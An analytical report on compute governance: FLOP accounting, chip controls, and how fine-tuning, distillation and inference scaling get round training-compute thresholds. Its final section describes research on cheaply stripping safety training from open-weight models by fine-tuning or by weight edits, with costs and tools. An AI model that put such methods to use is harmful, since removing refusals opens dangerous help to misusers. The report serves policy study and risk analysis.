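# Low-compute routes to dangerous AI capability and the limits of chip governance aimed at pretraining

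## Why large training runs became the point of control, and which routes avoid them

Compute governance means using control over computing hardware to influence who builds AI systems and which ones they build. Most proposals target the largest training runs, because these need tens of thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive, bulky and come from a handful of suppliers. Since about 2010, the runs that used the most compute have also tended to produce the most capable models. But an actor can gain capability with less training compute by altering a model that someone else has trained, training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, or using more compute each time a model runs. People disagree about how far these routes weaken the case for controlling large clusters, and much of the disagreement is about how developers make models and what it takes to run them.

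### Making and running a language model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed scheme for combining them. It takes text split into word fragments, called tokens, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Development starts with pretraining, in which the developer runs trillions of tokens of text and other data through the model. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the predictions slightly more accurate. The remaining prediction error is called the loss.

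A pretrained model is good at continuing text but not much use as an assistant. Post-training covers all later changes to its weights, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits this stage with teaching Anthropic's Claude models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful and harmless assistants. Models' refusals of dangerous requests also come largely from post-training.

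Inference means running a trained model. A user supplies text and the model produces a reply token by token, while its weights don't change. The weights are a file, and anyone who has it can run the model, copy it and train it further. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep the file on their own servers and sell access to the outputs.

Researchers measure the work involved in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Two rules of thumb cover most cases:

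training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

inference compute ≈ 2 × parameters, for each token

Both formulas go back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and *CWM* (2025), a report on an open-weight coding model, shows where their factors come from. To process one token, the computer performs two operations per weight: it multiplies the weight by an input and adds the product to a running total. Inference needs only this forward pass. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how the error would change with each weight and each input. The backward pass takes about four operations per weight, so training takes about six in total. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of predicting how models improve with scale, uses the same accounting. The formulas omit attention, the step that relates each token to the others in the text. Attention adds little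 computation per token as long as the model's internal width is well above a twelfth of the text's length in tokens, so for very long documents the formulas underestimate the total.

Many current models send each token through only part of their weights. For these models, both formulas should use the number of active parameters, those that process a given token. According to a reader's comment on the online essay *my picture of the present in ai*, about one in thirty parameters is active in Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model. Using fewer parameters per token reduces the arithmetic, but the machine still has to store all the weights.

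Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion active parameters on 42 trillion tokens. The first formula gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4.2 × 10^13), or about 10^26 FLOP, for the training run. The second gives 8 × 10^15 FLOP for a reply of 10,000 tokens. Training the model takes as much compute as generating about twelve billion such replies. An actor who already has the weights and needs only a few thousand replies would use less than a millionth of the compute the developer used for training.

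### A yardstick of 10^26 FLOP

A training run of 10^26 FLOP is a convenient baseline for comparing methods that use less compute. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) assume that an H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia, peaks at 990 trillion operations a second and achieves 30% of that in practice. At that rate, the run takes about 94 million chip-hours, or three months on 43,000 H100s.

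Estimates of the price of a large training run vary widely. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give $70 million, using a rental price of $1.80 per chip-hour that they call rather optimistic. Sastry and colleagues give at least $100 million, but the chip speed and hourly price ($5.60) in their footnote imply a figure closer to $520 million. These estimates cover only the chips, not salaries or the experiments that precede the final run.

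In early 2024 Sastry and colleagues knew of no public model that had reached 10^26 FLOP. That is still about the scale of a frontier run, which produces one of the most capable models of its time. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year used less than that, including some that set performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The total includes post-training, according to a later clarification cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A reply to that post rightly notes that the largest Claude models may have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" of them.

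### Why regulators looked to chips

A government that wants to influence AI development could try to control the data, the algorithms, the researchers, the chips or the finished models. Sastry and colleagues compared these on four properties, and only chips scored high on all four.

Large concentrations of compute are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and the data centres that house such clusters can cover several football fields and need permits and a grid connection. However, an operator could build underground, and satellite images do not show whether a data centre is being used to train a model or forecast the weather. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can deny others access to it, and a chip busy with one job is unavailable for another. By contrast, anyone can copy published algorithms and data at almost no cost.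 In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method.

Compute is also easier to quantify than research talent, which has no comparable unit. An inspector can count chips and look up their rated speed, and a developer can use the first formula above to estimate the size of a run before it begins. The supply chain is also concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips and depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips. Controls at these points could leave ordinary computing almost untouched, since fewer than one in 400,000 chips made in 2022 were data-centre AI chips.

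In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) accepts that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, but finds that in practice the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical check.

This matters mainly because compute has tracked capability fairly well. The compute used to train notable models has doubled about every six months since 2010, much faster than chips have become cheaper, because companies kept finding that larger runs were worth the cost. Researchers use the term "scaling laws" for the underlying pattern, in which the loss falls along a smooth curve as compute, data and model size grow together. Capability improves less smoothly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* uses OpenAI's GPT-3 to show how a skill can seem to appear all at once. Early versions scored close to zero on arithmetic,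 and then performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

Heim and Koessler link training compute to risk through three imperfect correlations, between compute and loss, loss and capability, and capability and risk. They therefore call training compute a very crude proxy for risk and want regulators to use it only as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, one of several laws with a threshold in training FLOP. Counting only pretraining therefore missed little of the total. Heim and Koessler found that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of for a general model.

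According to Radar Digital's report of figures that Kaplan published, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its o3 model but scored lower, 137 against 149. The test conditions differed, so the exact gaps may be unreliable. Still, the rise in scores across three Anthropic models with almost the same loss suggests that pretraining no longer determines what a model can do.

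Sastry and colleagues expect governments to regulate the use of AI, as they do with most products, but doubt that this would be enough for the worst risks. A single copy of a model runs on so little compute that nobody could find all the copies. Developers may publish the weights, or thieves may steal them, and legal penalties will not deter everyone who obtains them. They therefore argue that it is easier to intervene before the model exists. This is a good argument, but if copies need little compute and are hard to find, controlling the training run does little about a model that has already been released or stolen. In the same comparison that gave compute top marks, Sastry and colleagues rated a trained model low on detectability and quantifiability.

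### Where the cheap routes leave the chain

Training-focused chip governance, the tracking, licensing or restriction of AI chips in order to control large training runs, depends on a chain:

chips → cluster → frontier run → weights → dangerous capability

An actor who wants a dangerous AI capability needs model weights good enough to provide it. If the only way to get those weights is a frontier training run, the actor needs a cluster of chips that a few companies make. Restricting the chips then restricts every later step. But this works only if each step is necessary, and each low-compute route avoids at least one of them.

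Fine-tuning existing weights skips the first three steps. The actor downloads or steals a model and changes its behaviour with further training. The aim may be to remove safeguards, so that the model stops refusing harmful requests, or to teach it something new. Somebody else paid for the original frontier run, perhaps in another country and before any controls applied.

Distillation lets an actor avoid a frontier training run by training its own model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The actor still needs chips to train the student, but that run can be much smaller than the teacher's, and Epoch AI notes that current policies typically count only the student's compute. The actor also needs a large supply of the teacher's outputs, which it can buy from a company that sells access or generate by running an open-weight model.

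Inference scaling departs from the chain at the final arrow. The weights stay the same, but the actor uses more inference compute on each task, for instance by letting the model reason at greater length or by generating many candidate answers and picking the best. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that raising the usual cap on inference compute in evaluations changes both measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks that AI agents can solve. Earlier AISI results on cyber tasks pointed the same way. So a set of weights has no single level of capability that a regulator could measure on the day training ends. This route can use a great many chips, but they need not all be in one cluster, because separate attempts at a problem can run on separate machines.

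An actor can also combine the routes, for example by fine-tuning open weights and then using a lot of compute at inference. Algorithmic progress lowers the compute needed to match the capabilities of a given frontier run. Specialised scientific models are a separate gap. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10^23 FLOP to train, a thousandth of the 10^26 FLOP yardstick, and no control designed for frontier language models would have detected it.

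### Which capabilities, and in whose hands

"Dangerous capability" has a fairly narrow meaning in this debate, which includes serious help with biological or cyber attacks. The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, described the biological side as "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to biological weapons. This is a useful test because it depends on what a model adds to what a person could already do.

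The other part is autonomous AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the end point as a system that could design its own successor, and reports that today's models have not reached it, although Claude already writes a significant proportion of the company's code. Anthropic's safety policy sets an earlier threshold, the point at which AI assistance doubles the pace of progress in capabilities. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) recounts that the company declared in November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models. In an assessment dated a day earlier, the company concluded that its newest released model had probably not met it. The two parts have very different hardware needs. A few good answers might be enough to help a would-be poisoner, whereas AI research consists largely of experiments, which need chips of their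 own.

Which routes are practical depends just as much on who is seeking the capability. A few people with some rented chips may need to succeed only once, so one slow copy of a model could be enough. Such a group has little hope of breaking into a well-defended laboratory and depends mostly on weights that others have released or leaked. It needs a model capable enough for its purpose, whether or not better ones exist elsewhere.

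To compete, a company must keep up with its rivals and pay for enough inference to serve its customers. It also has an address and a bank account, so regulators can enforce rules against it. A company need not be a famous laboratory to have plenty of hardware, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

A state can afford a training run of 10^26 FLOP if it can get the chips. If it can't, its intelligence services might steal a model's weights instead. But one stolen model is unlikely to meet its needs for long, because a government that wants AI for cyber operations or research will want to run thousands of copies at once, month after month, and to replace them when its rivals' models improve.

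## Three views of what the cheap routes do to chip governance

Almost everyone who writes about the low-compute routes accepts that fine-tuning takes little compute and that many models do better when they reason for longer. They disagree about whether an actor who uses these methods still depends on a large cluster somewhere. Some think so, and conclude that chip controls still constrain these actors. Others think actors now depend so little on large clusters that they can get round the controls. A third group expects the controls to work for a while and then fail, and wants governments to use that time to build defences.

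The same person can hold more than one of these views. Lennart Heim, a compute governance researcher, has co-written papers that defend training-compute thresholds and papers about preparing for the spread of dangerous models.

### Control still binds

The argument for relying on chips runs roughly as follows:

1. Every cheap route starts from a model that somebody trained at great expense, or from that model's outputs.
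2. At any given time, more training compute produces a more capable model, and this remains true however much inference compute each model gets.
3. Anyone who wants to use a model on a large scale needs many chips to run it.
4. So whoever controls large concentrations of chips has a say in which capabilities come into existence and in how widely people can use them.

Heim and Koessler argue that developers can't easily cheat a limit on training compute. If a law applied to models that score above a certain mark on a benchmark, a developer could adjust its model to score lower and keep nearly all of its abilities. But with the same architecture and training algorithm, a developer who uses less compute gets a weaker model, which is what the regulator wanted. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, but Heim and Koessler regard this as natural progress, not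 circumvention. That distinction helps a regulator who wants to catch cheats, but not one who fears a particular capability, since the capability takes less compute to reach either way.

They would leave fine-tuning and other improvements made after pretraining out of the compute count, although they cite an estimate that such improvements can be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute. Downstream developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and measuring every version would be extremely burdensome. They propose that evaluators fine-tune the original model themselves and apply other known enhancements during testing, to find out how much a later user could get from it. The regulator can then concentrate on one large run instead of thousands of small alterations. It gets good information about a model before release but has no control over the weights afterwards.

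Inference scaling would undermine the argument if it let small models overtake large ones. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared benchmark results and found that models trained with more compute scored higher at any inference budget. If that holds generally, extra inference also helps the owners of the largest models, and an actor who can't carry out a frontier training run stays behind them.

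Running a model takes chips, so controlling them can still matter after training. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that an actor's compute limits how many copies of a model it can run, as well as how capable a model it can train. A government that controls access to large amounts of compute could therefore stop a harmful deployment of a model even if it had failed to prevent the training. The online essay *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* argues similarly that if a state steals a frontier model, a rival with more chips and electricity may still be able to outcompete it.

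This argument is strong when the actor is a company or a state, but much weaker when it is a small group that wants a few dangerous answers. Larger runs produce better models, but a model from a smaller run, or one that anybody could download last year, may already be good enough to do harm.

### The cheap routes bypass control

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, made the broadest attack on compute as a measure of risk in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), before reasoning models had become common. She argues that capability depends on data quality, training methods and architecture as well as compute, and that all of these change quickly. Researchers also have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. A legislator who writes a fixed FLOP threshold into law is therefore guessing, and Hooker notes that no government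 had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26.

Her evidence includes many small models that beat large ones. Aya 23 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On one public leaderboard, the best scores from models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. But these comparisons set newer models against older ones, and a model's parameter count is not its training compute, because a developer can train a small model on much more text. The comparisons show that the compute needed for a given performance falls over time, which Heim and Koessler accept, but not that compute makes little difference between models built at the same time with the same methods.

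Two of Hooker's other points are harder to answer. First, two models would have the same training FLOP even if only one had received safety training, although the other poses far more risk. Second, people rarely use a model by itself. They connect it to search engines, databases, software tools and other models, which can make the whole system much more capable while adding little or nothing to the training FLOP.

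Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's essay lacks nuance about what thresholds are for. They also call compute a crude proxy and want to use it only as a first filter, so they and Hooker differ mainly on whether it is good enough for that. The answer depends on which errors the filter makes, because evaluators can clear a harmless model that it flags but may never examine a dangerous one that it misses. Low-compute routes cause the second, more serious kind of error, since they add capability to models that stay below the threshold.

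The philosopher Toby Ord describes one way this could happen. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, starts from the purpose of a threshold, which is to separate models that could be dangerous from the great majority that couldn't. But with enough inference compute, a model from below the line might perform as well as one from above it. Ord offers a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

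Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold in the revoked US executive order. Someone then runs it with 10,000 times (four orders of magnitude) the usual inference compute. Under the rule, this is equivalent to 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude more training compute, so the model performs roughly like one trained with 10^27 FLOP, well above the threshold.

Nobody could apply this multiplier to every task that a popular model performs, but an actor could apply an even larger one, such as 100,000, to a few important tasks. Ord calculates that someone with a single question could have the model generate trillions of tokens before the compute used became noticeable compared with that of pretraining.

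Adding inference compute to the threshold wouldn't solve the problem neatly. A training threshold applies to a model, whereas the amount of inference depends on what each user does with it, so a regulator would have to govern uses, which is harder. Inference is also easier to spread over many sites than training. In a revised version of *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) expects this to weaken data-centre monitoring, chip export controls and rules that require cloud companies to identify their customers.

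Ord's main reservation is that many methods of using extra inference stop helping after a certain point, and getting further takes substantial research. A model at the level of GPT-4 might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference. Ord originally warned that inference scaling threatened to break the whole approach of training-compute thresholds, but in the revised version he concludes that it complicates them and that governments need not abandon them. Models with a lot of training compute can use extra inference too, and will probably remain the most capable. Ord's view of how models rank is therefore close to Heim and Koessler's, but he still warns that a model ranked well below the best may be dangerous.

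*The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi's poster at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, calls the problem "threshold decoupling". Its main example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 but was trained with about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's threshold of 10^25. This is good evidence that a threshold can miss a very capable model, but weaker evidence that inference was the reason, because o1 also reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek may have needed less training compute because it had better methods or data.

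Piochi identifies two further gaps. "Evaluation staleness" arises when a developer tests a model at one inference budget and someone later runs it at a higher one. The test results then apply to a weaker system than the one in use. This is also a problem for Heim and Koessler, whose filter is useful only if the evaluations that follow it are sound. "Reasoning opacity" is the difficulty of checking how a model reached its answer. Some companies hide the intermediate reasoning, and even where auditors can read it, it may not reflect what determined the output.

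All three gaps widen when a model works as an agent, taking many steps with software tools. One task can involve hundreds of calls to the model, each with its own long reasoning. Piochi imagines a cybersecurity agent built on a model below the threshold. The model looks safe when tested alone with an ordinary amount of inference compute, but it could be much more dangerous with web access, a place to run code and time to try different approaches. *The Inference Gap* finds that AI companies' own safety policies also rely on training-time capability, and proposes that regulators govern inference settings in their own right.

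### When running the model is the expensive part

Part of Ord's analysis supports the opposite view. If pretraining stops growing and new capability comes from using 100 times more inference on each task, a given stock of chips can do only a hundredth as many tasks as it could with an equally capable model that didn't need the extra inference. Someone who steals the weights avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for the inference behind every answer. At the scale on which leading companies use their models, that inference would cost more than the theft saved.

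Open weights would matter less for the same reason. If a model's ability comes from inference, each user has to supply the compute for it, whereas the developer of a pretrained model has already supplied most of the compute before giving the model away. Ord concludes that securing weights would become somewhat less valuable and that open-weight models would become somewhat less important, both as a benefit and as a risk.

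This supports the view that chips are still a constraint, though it moves the constraint from training to use. Inference scaling makes stolen weights less useful to a state, which would need a large supply of chips to get much out of them. But the revised report makes an exception for someone who needs a model for only a small number of tasks, such as finding information about chemical or biological weapons. That person can run a lot of inference on each task, and inference scaling increases the number of models that are good enough, so stolen weights become more useful to a terrorist.

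Companies might also use the extra inference during training, which is the other half of Ord's case. A developer uses a great deal of inference compute to get better answers than usual from a model, then trains a new model to give those better answers without the extra compute. The new model becomes the starting point for another round. This procedure is called iterated distillation and amplification.

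AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, shows that a network can improve by training on the results of its own search. The network began with random weights and was given only the rules of the game. In each round, two copies played 25,000 games against each other, using a search program that ran the network thousands of times to look several moves ahead. The developers then trained the network to predict, from each position, the move the search had chosen and who would win. After 40 days and 29 million games, the system had an estimated rating of 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without any search, the final network reached 3,055, about the level of a professional.

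If this worked for language models, it would remove much of the protection that expensive inference provides. The developer would run the long deliberation once, during training, and anyone who later obtained the weights could use the improved ability at little expense. But Go has clear rules and a definite winner, which most tasks given to language models lack. Ord doubts that the method will transfer easily and, as of late 2025, had seen no laboratory use it successfully on language models. Ruiloba Portilla still considers it the more serious challenge, partly because falling inference prices make the necessary training data cheaper.

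This argument against chip control is less direct than Ord's point about deployment. The compute for generating the answers counts towards the training total under the EU's AI Act, so a long series of rounds could take a model over the threshold. Ord worries about timing, because the Act requires oversight only when a company places a model on the EU market. A company could therefore make much better models for its own use without outsiders knowing.

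### Distillation and export controls

Most of these criticisms concern thresholds in domestic law. Distillation raises the same problem for export controls, which the United States has used since 2022 to try to keep high-end chips from China. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, argues that the controls cover the wrong thing. Distillation requires only the teacher model's outputs, which American companies sell to anyone with a subscription. Hardware restrictions cannot stop those outputs from crossing a border.

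Elbaum argues, partly by elimination, that distillation probably explains a significant part of how Chinese models have come close to American ones. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's high-end AI compute, and China has about 15%. In Elbaum's view, other advantages could not have made up for so large a shortage, and renting chips abroad makes up for only part of it. This is plausible, but it would be more convincing if someone had measured how much those other factors contribute. Elbaum concedes that separating out the effect of distillation would be complex.

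Those who think chip controls still constrain developers reply that distillation needs a teacher model, so without a frontier training run there would be nothing to copy. Distillation might keep a developer close behind the leaders without ever letting it pass them. That limit would matter a great deal in a race between states, but it would offer little protection if a model slightly behind the frontier could already help someone attack a power grid.

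Somala's *Ban the H20* criticizes the same export controls for a different reason, arguing that they concentrated on chips for training and failed to restrict China's access to chips that are good at inference, such as Nvidia's H20. If running models has become an important source of capability, a government that relies on export controls has more reason to restrict inference hardware.

Elbaum, who argues that control has failed, proposes giving the US military exclusive access to new models for a period before their public release, so that it could use them before rivals had copied them. The proposal is meant to gain time rather than close the gap for good.

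### Control buys time

Pilz and colleagues explain why any control of this kind might be temporary. A model's performance depends on how much its developer spends on compute and how much performance each dollar buys. Each dollar buys more as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

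The improvement has two effects. The *access effect* is that more actors can reach a given level of performance, because the investment it requires keeps falling. The *performance effect* is that actors already ahead can also advance, because the same investment yields more and more performance.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two fit together. A laboratory can spend $100 million on a training run, a company $10 million and a small group $1 million. At the start, a model with dangerous capability X would cost $1 billion to train. Each period, the cost of training any given model falls tenfold for everyone.

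| Period | Cost of training a model with X | Who can train one | What the laboratory's $100 million would have cost at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | Nobody | $100 million |
| 1 | $100 million | The laboratory | $1 billion |
| 2 | $10 million | The laboratory and the company | $10 billion |
| 3 | $1 million | All three | $100 billion |

The small group obtains X two periods after the laboratory does. By then, the laboratory can train a model that would have taken a hundred times the investment that X originally required. The laboratory has kept its lead but hasn't stopped X from spreading. People who focus on the lead will think that compute still determines who is ahead, while those who focus on the spread of X will think that control has failed.

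Pilz and colleagues see the critical period as the time between when an AI developer discovers a dangerous capability and when malicious actors gain it. During this period, the developer can test its models for dangerous abilities, warn the government, and use its better models for defence, for instance to find flaws in software before attackers do. Governments can restrict other things an attacker would need, such as laboratory equipment or made-to-order DNA. Overseeing the largest users of compute is useful because they will probably discover new dangers first.

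The example assumes that everyone has to train their own models, which isn't true when low-compute routes are available. If the laboratory publishes its weights in period 1, the small group can have X immediately instead of in period 3, provided it can run the model. The same is true if someone steals the weights and passes them on. Distillation and fine-tuning could also shorten the interval, but how much depends on how well they work. A government that wants to preserve the interval therefore has to care about what happens to frontier weights as well as who can train frontier models.

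The policy researcher Helen Toner turned this reasoning into a strategy in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI from terrorists indefinitely by tracking chips, securing weights and building safeguards into models. Toner distinguishes between a *frontier target*, which is whatever the best models can do at the time, and a *fixed-capability target*, which is a particular ability, such as helping a novice to make smallpox. Chip controls suit frontier targets, since the leading developers need enormous clusters, but they don't suit fixed-capability targets, because a given ability takes less compute every year until it runs on hardware that nobody could hope to track.

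She compares this with nuclear weapons. If technology kept reducing the uranium needed for a bomb, inspectors could begin by watching enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Control would become both more intrusive and less effective. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* also uses this comparison. Nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and even military confrontation, and it was enforceable only because weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck.

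Toner's alternative is to use what she calls *adaptation buffers*. A buffer begins when people can clearly see that a dangerous capability is coming and ends when the capability becomes widely available:

length of buffer = date of wide availability − date of clear warning

A government can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread, for example by encouraging companies to keep their newest models private for a time, or by getting earlier warning through better forecasts and tests. During the buffer, it might help power companies and hospitals improve their computer security, or it might stockpile protective equipment and expand disease monitoring. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that can help novices create known pathogens.

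Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) make a related case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They argue that controlling which systems people develop and how those systems spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it also obstructs beneficial uses. They present adaptation as a complement to control, and define it as reducing the harm expected from a given capability that has spread to a given extent. Heim is a co-author. His position is consistent, because someone can support a threshold for the early warning it gives and still expect the models it identifies to spread.

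The value of this plan depends on how much defenders can do with the time. Software companies can often repair a flaw before attackers exploit it. Defence may be harder in biology. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one. They think governments may still have to limit the spread of capabilities that strongly favour attackers. Defenders also lose some of their advantage if progress in a field reaches a ceiling, because the leaders stop improving while everyone else catches up, although the leaders could still run many more copies of their models.

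Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short for adaptation to work, particularly if several threats arrive at once. She also mentions that someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Fine-tuning and inference scaling are obvious candidates. If evaluators had tested those models only at low inference budgets, the warning might come after the capability had spread, leaving no buffer.

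She also does not apply the argument to AI systems that escape human control. People have long experience of adapting to the misuse of new tools, but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves. She has often found that people who call for nonproliferation to stop terrorists are, when pressed, at least as worried about losing control of AI. Some of the disagreement over chip governance therefore arises because people are worried about different dangers.

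### Where the facts would settle the argument

Some of the remaining disagreement is about values, such as how much surveillance is acceptable to prevent a rare disaster. But a good deal of it turns on facts that people can measure, or at least estimate:

- How much does it cost to remove the safety training from an open-weight model? If almost anyone can do it, a developer's safeguards add very little time once the weights are public.

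- Does fine-tuning add dangerous ability, or does it only uncover what pretraining put there? Heim and Koessler's plan works best if a thorough test of the original model reveals nearly everything that a later user could get from it. New abilities taught with little compute would escape that test.

- How much of a teacher's capability can distillation carry into a student? A student that only sounds like its teacher is no great threat to export controls. One that can solve new and difficult problems is.

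- To what extent can inference compute replace training compute? Ord's example needs a gain of almost three orders of magnitude. Plateaus could make that impossible for most tasks and still leave it possible for a few dangerous ones.

- What hardware does it take to run open or stolen frontier weights? There is a large difference between needing a warehouse of chips and needing one expensive machine, and the answer may be different for a few questions and for a national cyber programme.

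- Do the cheap routes always need someone else's frontier run? If they do, stopping the leaders would eventually slow the followers as well. If followers can advance without them, restricting a few large clusters achieves less.

- How fast is the training compute for a given capability falling? This sets the length of the delay for actors who have to train their own models, and a government that expects ten years will make different plans from one that expects eighteen months.

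- Which of these routes do existing laws and proposed agreements count? A rule that measures only pretraining and one that also covers later training can treat the same model quite differently.

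## What it costs to remove safety training from open-weight models

Most developers of open-weight models train them to refuse dangerous requests before release. After release, that training is almost the only protection left. A company that hosts its own model can also filter questions and answers, close accounts and withdraw the model, but someone running a private copy can leave out the filters, and nobody can recall the file. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) concludes that safety training is the only safeguard that still applies after release. Concordia AI, which works on AI safety, wrote the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models and so has an interest in open release.

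### Why refusal is easy to undo

According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, and that knowledge is hard to remove. Safety training uses far less data and teaches the model when to decline, but a model that declines to discuss poisons still has whatever it learned about chemistry. Someone who wants the answer only has to train the model to stop declining, which also takes little data.

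*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews research on removing safety training and describes safety behaviour as shallow and easy to reverse. In one experiment it cites, about a hundred examples were enough to remove it. In another, fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's refusals even though nobody was trying to remove them. This suggests that refusal is a light adjustment that almost any later training can disturb, rather than something closely tied to the model's knowledge.

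There are two broad ways to remove safety training. One is to fine-tune the model until it stops refusing, which takes examples, some skill and enough computing power to run the backward pass as well as the forward one. The other is to find the single pattern of activity inside the network that refusal largely depends on, and suppress it by editing the weights directly. An edit is usually cheaper, but it can only unlock capabilities the model already has, whereas fine-tuning might also add new ones. The difference also matters for regulation because a direct edit uses no training compute.

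### From $200 to a few minutes

Llama 2 70B was the most capable open-weight model when Meta released it in 2023. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) describes how the researchers removed the safety training from its chat version on one GPU for less than $200. One engineer did most of the work. The original model refused 618 of 783 harmful requests (78.9%), while the altered one refused three (0.4%). Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, went from 0.62 to 0.63. The researchers counted refusals by searching the answers for stock phrases, which would miss some evasive replies, but that could hardly explain so large a fall.

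The cost of removing safety training from an open-weight model fell by a factor of about eighty within a year. In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) removed it from Llama 3 70B with a standard method that took 45 minutes on one GPU and cost less than $2.50. A newer method took 30 minutes. The smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, took one minute, or half an hour on a free online service. According to Volkov, the time had fallen from hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024, and another two- to tenfold reduction seemed possible in 2025.

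Volkov also found very little loss of ability on exam-style tests. The measure of harmful behaviour is less informative because it counts attempts to answer, so a model that produced gibberish could score well. The exam results make gibberish unlikely, but neither experiment tested whether the answers would help anyone cause harm. The two experiments are good evidence that refusals are cheap to remove, but how much danger this creates depends on what the model knows.

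The compute involved is tiny compared with pretraining. Thirty minutes is 1,800 seconds. Suppose the GPU performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is generous, since the Nvidia A100 that Volkov used for the standard method can't reach that speed even at its peak. Removing the safeguards would then have taken

1,800 × (4 × 10^14) ≈ 7 × 10^17 FLOP

Meta trained Llama 3 70B on about 15 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb for training compute gives

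6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 6 × 10^24 FLOP

Pretraining therefore took almost nine million times as much compute. The difference in cost is similar. If H100s ran at 30% of their peak speed and rented for $1.80 an hour, pretraining the model would cost about $11 million.

Customers can also compromise the safety training of closed models that companies let them fine-tune through a paid service. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which this took only ten examples and less than $0.20 for an OpenAI model. The paper concludes that restricting open weights would not address the more fundamental problem. Closed models do share the weakness, and exploiting it costs no more than it does with open models, but OpenAI can check the data that customers upload, cancel an account or withdraw the service. A developer that releases the weights permanently loses such options, as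 UK AISI pointed out in July 2026.

### Ready-made tools and the largest models

By 2026, people no longer needed to be researchers to do this, because they could use software that somebody else had written. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) carries an investigation by the Financial Times and the AI safety group Alice. The Financial Times used a freely available program to strip the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions about poisons that the original had refused. The article doesn't identify the machine used or measure how much ability the model lost, so the ten minutes is hard to compare with Volkov's thirty. The reduction in the skill required is clearer.

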